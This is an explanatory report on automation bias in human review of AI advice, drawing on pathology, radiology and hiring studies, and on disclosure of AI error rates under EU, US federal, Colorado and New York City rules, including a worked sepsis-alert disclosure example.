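If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates with and without AI. The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate. This is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. But the experts also abandoned correct estimates after wrong advice from the AI, at a rate of about 7%. Under time pressure, they did this no more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

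Questionnaires about trust can't replace these measures. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Whether people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever performed better (g = −0.23).

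The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46 compared with people alone). When the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same set-up for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

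Most of those experiments predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' own checks of that work were small. Still, the two bodies of research barely overlap and their results agree, so the shortfall is unlikely to be limited to older systems.

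*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) shows why comparing average scores isn't enough. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those who couldn't scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. We can't tell from these scores whether physicians rejected good advice or never asked for it, and a hospital would need a different remedy for each problem.

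### Whether machine-specific errors are harder to catch

In Estévez Almenzar's face-matching study, most of the machine's false matches were errors that people rarely make, so a reviewer should find them easy to catch. But the people in that study hadn't seen the machine's answer, and seeing it can make a large difference to a person's judgment.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, each experience group rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the share fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Being able to read most mammograms correctly therefore gave limited protection against a wrong suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged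 trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Bias against a group is even harder to catch, because a reviewer may see nothing odd in any single case. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from a model built for accuracy, which favoured men and Germans, and others from a model designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, reported that the professionals often ignored the advice in ways that matched their own prejudices. An evaluator should therefore calculate correction and wrongful override rates separately for each group of applicants.

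People don't seem especially put off by mistakes that a human would be unlikely to make. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it. Bids fell from $0.27 after one error in ten to $0.21 after five in ten, but did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25). The bids measure people's willingness to use the tool, not their success at catching its mistakes.

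None of these experiments directly compares how often reviewers catch machine-specific errors with how often they catch errors that people also make. A researcher could take cases that reviewers normally get right, attach to each either a mistake that colleagues often make or one that only the machine makes, and count how many of each kind the reviewers correct. It is reasonable to expect blatant errors to be easier to catch than plausible ones, whether a person or a machine made them, but there is little basis yet for a general claim about machine-specific errors.

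### What reviewers know about the system

The way an employer describes a system may affect how carefully people check its output. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 finance and human resources managers five documents containing errors. They told each manager that the drafter was either an AI tool, an AI employee called "ALEX-3", or a human employee called Alex.

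On average, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers found a difference only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. Among them, the "AI employee" label, compared with "AI tool", lowered the F1 score for finding errors by about 7 points from 44, or 16%. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct. With the "AI employee" label, these managers also assigned less responsibility to themselves and were 22 percentage points more likely to request another review, which might catch some of the errors they missed.

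The draft is preliminary and the subgroup is small. In the researchers' initial survey, 23% of managers worked at such firms, which would be about 190 of the 813, split among three labels. The result is a good reason to test how a company's own staff respond to such labels, but it doesn't show that calling software an employee generally makes people careless.

The evidence for telling people about a system's weaknesses is more promising. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells with an AI's help. On the type of pattern where the AI's advice was wrong, people told that it was "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told, equivalently, that it was "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing. The warning didn't make people do worse when the advice was right. However, the task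 was simple enough for participants to see the answer for themselves, which a loan officer can't do.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings on 72 physicians, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Some physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light also depends on the accuracy of the other models, which may share ChatGPT's errors.

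The evidence that confidence scores and explanations help is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from either in their 2024 analysis. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to better results than people achieved alone, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't undo the harm from biased recommendations.

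An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the skin disease study, physicians abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the model, but in only 2 of 25 when they didn't. Physicians who had been wrong also adopted correct advice more often when they saw support for it (77% of cases) than when they didn't (34%). Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the sources at random, so some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

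When a model is uncertain, showing reviewers its answers may help least on the questions it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people on the 46 questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it had got wrong.

### When review helps and when it adds error

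The case for review is strongest when the reviewer can check the output against something the machine didn't use or might have misread. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a language model's responses. They usually identified such errors, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. A cardiologist can compare a claim about a scan with the scan report. (The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may omit fabrications that they overlooked.)

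Review can also be safe when the machine is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the model made 120 wrong predictions in 5,264 assisted readings, and adopting a wrong prediction made the pathologist's diagnosis worse in only 12. But a low rate of automation bias doesn't prove that review improved on the model. For review to do so at the model's 97.7% accuracy, pathologists would have to correct wrong predictions at more than about 43 times the rate at which they wrongly override correct ones.

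Reviewers also have little reason to look for errors when errors are rare. If checking a case takes five minutes and the machine is right 98% of the time, a reviewer will spend over four hours, on average, for each error she could catch. *Delegation and Verification under AI* uses a mathematical model to show that a worker with no psychological bias may rationally stop checking when the effort outweighs what she gains from it. In the model, tiny differences in how reliably workers can verify an output lead to very different behaviour. An employer who wants real checks must therefore allow time for them and reward people for doing them.

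A reviewer is most likely to add errors when the machine is clearly more accurate, she has only the same information, and she is free to override it. She may still be better on some kinds of case, so removing her from every decision would be too crude. An evaluator can use the three records to compare corrections with wrongful overrides for each kind of case, then let reviewers overrule the machine where they have done more good than harm. For other kinds, the employer could require each override to have a reason based on information the machine lacked, or a second person's agreement. These rules need testing on new cases, because a reviewer who made four corrections and two wrongful overrides may have been lucky.

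## Disclosing known errors and uncertainties

A reviewer can concentrate on a system's weak spots only if somebody has told her what they are. Hospital managers, regulators and patients need much of the same information but rarely see the test data, so they depend on what the developer or hospital publishes, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

### What a reader needs to know

A useful disclosure lets readers estimate how often the system will be wrong about the people they are responsible for. The hypothetical hospital could publish the disclosure below. Its totals match the original example, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

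| | |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Prompts a nurse to check an adult on a general ward for sepsis. Silence does not rule out sepsis. Staff should not use the score to choose a treatment. |
| Outcome and labels | "Sepsis" means a diagnosis in the discharge record. A specialist re-read 200 charts with that diagnosis and disagreed with 14. Nobody re-read charts without it. An alert counts as correct only if it came before a doctor ordered antibiotics. |
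| Test population and dates | All 10,000 adults on general wards in March 2026. Staff did not see the scores. |
| Calibration near the 15% threshold | Of 600 patients with scores between 12% and 18%, 84 had sepsis: 14% (11–17). Of the 60 who were 80 or over, 15 had it: 25% (16–37). The score probably understates their risk. |
| Conditions not tested | Children, maternity wards, patients transferred from other hospitals, and any month except March. |
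| Human baseline | Nurses recorded whether they suspected sepsis in 1,000 of the test patients. They identified 33 of the 50 cases and raised 57 false alarms. The alert identified 40 and raised 95. Both missed the same 5 cases. |
| Changes since launch in June 2026 | Same model and threshold. The wards got new thermometers in August, and nobody has measured the error rates since. |

| At the 15% threshold | Patients | Had sepsis | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
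|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 9,400 | 440 | 83% (79–86) | 9% (9–10) | 31% (28–34) |
| 80 or over | 600 | 60 | 60% (47–71) | 25% (22–29) | 21% (16–28) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 80% (76–83) | 10% (9–11) | 30% (27–32) |

The manager of a ward for elderly patients can see that the alert misses about two in five sepsis cases in that group, and that the true figure could be from under a third to over a half. Another hospital can combine the sensitivity and false positive rate with its own base rate to estimate how many of its alerts would be false, provided its patients are similar. The human baseline shows what the alert adds. The alert caught 12 cases that the nurses hadn't suspected and missed 5 that they caught.

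The entry on labels matters because the way labels are defined can change the headline figure, as it did for Epic's first sepsis model. A buyer who knew only Epic's AUROC could not have anticipated the lower one that Michigan found.

### A vague version of the same disclosure

The hospital could instead publish this:

> Our sepsis alert uses advanced AI to help nurses recognise sepsis sooner. In a test on 10,000 real patients, it was nearly 90% accurate and identified more cases than experienced staff. We have tested it for differences between age groups and continue to monitor its use. It supports clinical judgement and does not replace it.

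Everything in the hospital's statement is true, but an alert that never sounded would have been more accurate than this one. The alert identified more cases than the nurses did, but it also raised two-thirds more false alarms. The hospital tested for differences between age groups, but the statement omits that it found a large one. "Monitor its use" could mean that someone counts the alerts each day, although nobody has checked their accuracy since the new thermometers arrived.

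The last sentence probably does the most harm. It makes the nurse responsible for catching errors but omits the fact that they are most common among patients over 80.

### Who writes disclosures and who reads them

Organisations use several kinds of document to disclose errors, and each has typical gaps.

| | Usual author | Main readers | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (a short summary of a model's purpose, testing and limits) | Developer | Buyers, other developers | How the model performs at the buyer's own site |
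| Instructions for use | Developer or seller | The organisation using the system | Changes after installation |
| Public register | Public body using the system | Residents, journalists | Error rates, and tools that nobody reported |
| Independent audit | Outside firm, often paid by the company it audits | Regulators, customers, applicants | Anything the law or contract doesn't ask for |
| Incident report | Developer or user | Regulator | Errors that nobody noticed, and the number of correct decisions |

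New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools under Local Law 35. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and the March 2026 list was the longest so far. The increase could mean that agencies use more tools, or only that they report more of them.

A register's entry for a tool can also be incomplete. Without error rates, for example, readers of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check could not see that the model had become fairer by some measures and less fair by another.

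Incident reports work best for errors that somebody is bound to notice, such as a wrongful arrest. A missed case of sepsis may look like an ordinary illness that got worse, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns that the model was wrong. Even accurate reports can't give an error rate, because ten reports of missed sepsis could come from a hospital that missed ten cases or from one that missed a hundred. A regulator therefore needs both incident reports, which can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, and test results, which show how common the known kinds are.

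### The European Union

Most of the disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers, the companies that develop or sell these systems, must make them appropriately accurate and state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The instructions must also give the intended purpose, known circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it, and organisations that use it must follow the instructions and monitor how it works. After the sale, providers must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

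These duties cover much of the hospital's model disclosure, but the Act does not explicitly require confidence intervals or a human baseline. The instructions also go to the hospital, not to patients.

Most of the duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the core rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, though some papers from 2026 still give that date. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of products already subject to EU safety law. National Law Review (2026) lists employment, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses with the earlier date, and medical devices among those with the later one. The postponement doesn't mention the articles on monitoring and incident reports, but these concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define such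 systems are among those postponed. In practice, the articles will probably have little effect until the new dates.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old alert outside these rules for as long as nobody redesigns it. That gives developers some reason to put off improvements, although it isn't obvious that retraining a model on newer records would count as a significant design change.

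The amendment also affects what providers will eventually have to disclose:

- By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. This could shorten the list for medical devices.
- By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template instead of the compulsory one originally planned.
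- If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", unless that provider had clearly ruled out such a use.
- Companies may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

Permission to use sensitive data removes a common excuse for not reporting error rates by group. But for organisations that only use a high-risk system, the amendment states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

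### The United States

American health regulators are withdrawing a disclosure rule that they announced in December 2023. The rule required developers of certified health-record software, which more than 96% of hospitals used, to give clinical users a consistent set of information about predictive tools (HHS, 2023). This information, which officials came to call an "AI model card", included how to use the tool, its known risks, inappropriate uses and how the developer maintains it, according to Healthcare Dive. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the rule covered tools supplied as part of the certified software.

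The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the software, proposed abolishing these requirements in December 2025 and published the final rule in October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts after objections, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34. ONC still removed the model card requirement, along with a requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027.

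Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and certain malfunctions. But some decision-support software doesn't count as a device, because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A hospital that buys such software should write the disclosures it wants into the contract, since federal certification will no longer provide them.

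Colorado has also reduced its requirements. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced it before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It keeps duties of transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026) but drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

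New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. It prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

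### What New York's bias audits disclosed

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city kept no public collection, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, published by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% used software to track applicants.

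That gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law. Some of this software may not score anyone, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the law's definition. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or decided it didn't apply. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, called this "null compliance".

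Of the audits that did appear, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below the American guideline of 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. These figures can be consistent because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one did would be 56%. A vendor could quote the 96% and a critic the 53%, so a disclosure should give the ratios themselves.

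Missing data make even the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. For example, if a tool selects 50% of men and 90 of 200 women (45%), the impact ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't give their sex and were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 36% (90/250, if none of the 50 were selected) to 56% (140/250, if all were). The ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12.

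Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. The true ratios could also be better than the published ones, but a reader who sees only "0.9" cannot tell how wide the range is.

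The law's measure can also differ from the decision an employer makes. For tools that give scores, auditors report the share of each group scoring above the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 55% of men and 45% of women will score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, it will interview 12.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women, a ratio of 0.64. The audit would be correct under the law's definition but would show a much smaller gap than the one applicants face.

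Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there are too few historical records, and 16% of the reports used it. Gerchick and colleagues found test data with scores from a random number generator, which will show no consistent bias however the tool works. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, which can hide disparities in particular jobs, as happened with pymetrics. An employer may publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to repeat the same results.

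Basic facts were often missing too. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify when the employer had started using the tool, and in 62% they could not identify which jobs it was for. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

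Enforcement has done little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits, including some of those with repeated results.) In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurate its compliance reviews were, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city has promised improvements.

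Several of the remedies Gerchick and colleagues propose would be cheap. Employers would send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Old audits would stay online. Each audit would identify the version of the tool and the period the data came from, in a format that software can read. Researchers could then find bad audits much faster, although these changes would not make those audits accurate.

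### Objections to disclosure

Companies often argue that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a reasonable concern about a model's code or exact inputs, but the hospital's disclosure contains neither. A competitor couldn't copy an alert just by learning that it misses 40% of cases among patients over 80. Disclosing that figure may reduce the vendor's sales, but only because it matters to buyers.

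When an outsider needs confidential material, a company can share it under restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues accepted non-disclosure terms about proprietary information in exchange for pymetrics' data, but the company had no right to edit or veto their research. Pymetrics was willing to share, but few vendors have an incentive to do so. The amended AI Act protects business secrets when companies under investigation exchange documents with the EU's AI Office, but lets the office disclose whatever it needs to prove a violation.

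Disclosure could also help people cheat. If a bank announces that its fraud model misses fraudulent transfers below £50, criminals will keep their transfers under that amount. The bank can publish overall error rates and share such details only with its regulator. Disclosing a sepsis alert's errors doesn't carry this risk, because patients gain nothing by exploiting them.

Vendors can also cheat. Gerchick and colleagues cite "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor tries several datasets or models and reports the one with the best figures. This supports stricter disclosure, because a vendor that has to register the test population, dates, groups and threshold before seeing any results has fewer chances to choose a flattering combination.

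The burden on developers was central to ONC's case for abolishing model cards. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that its proposals would save developers 1.4 million hours in the first year, an average of 4,000 per developer. That estimate is a poor guide to the burden of model cards because it covers the whole package, most of which had nothing to do with AI, and ONC later dropped many of the cuts.

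Dropping a disclosure saves developers time but can create work for everyone else. If a developer spends 200 hours on a disclosure that saves 700 hospitals two hours each, the net saving is 1,200 hours. The American Hospital Association, whose members buy these tools, asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). That request is some evidence that the information was useful to hospitals.

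A more serious objection is that nobody reads disclosures. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed to end the model card requirement. There is little evidence that model cards have improved patients' care, but the requirement had been in force for only about a year, which left little time to gather any. A disclosure can also help patients even if no nurse reads it, for example if a hospital's buying committee reads it and rejects the tool or raises its own questions about older patients.

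Some readers do notice disclosures but trust them too much. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, told HR Dive that buyers tend to take a finding at face value when they read that a product has been audited. Pymetrics had published pooled results that showed no measurable bias. Describing a product as "audited" or "passed" can therefore do more harm than disclosing nothing if it discourages an employer from checking the results for its own jobs.

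The hospital shouldn't expect nurses to read two tables mid-shift, so it could display a short warning next to each alert: "About 7 in 10 alerts are false. The system misses 1 in 5 cases, and 2 in 5 in patients over 80." Specific warnings have reduced errors in some experiments, but the hospital would still have to test whether this one changes what its nurses do. The warning also can't help patients for whom no alert sounds, so nurses on wards with many patients over 80 need to know before their shift begins how often the system misses cases.
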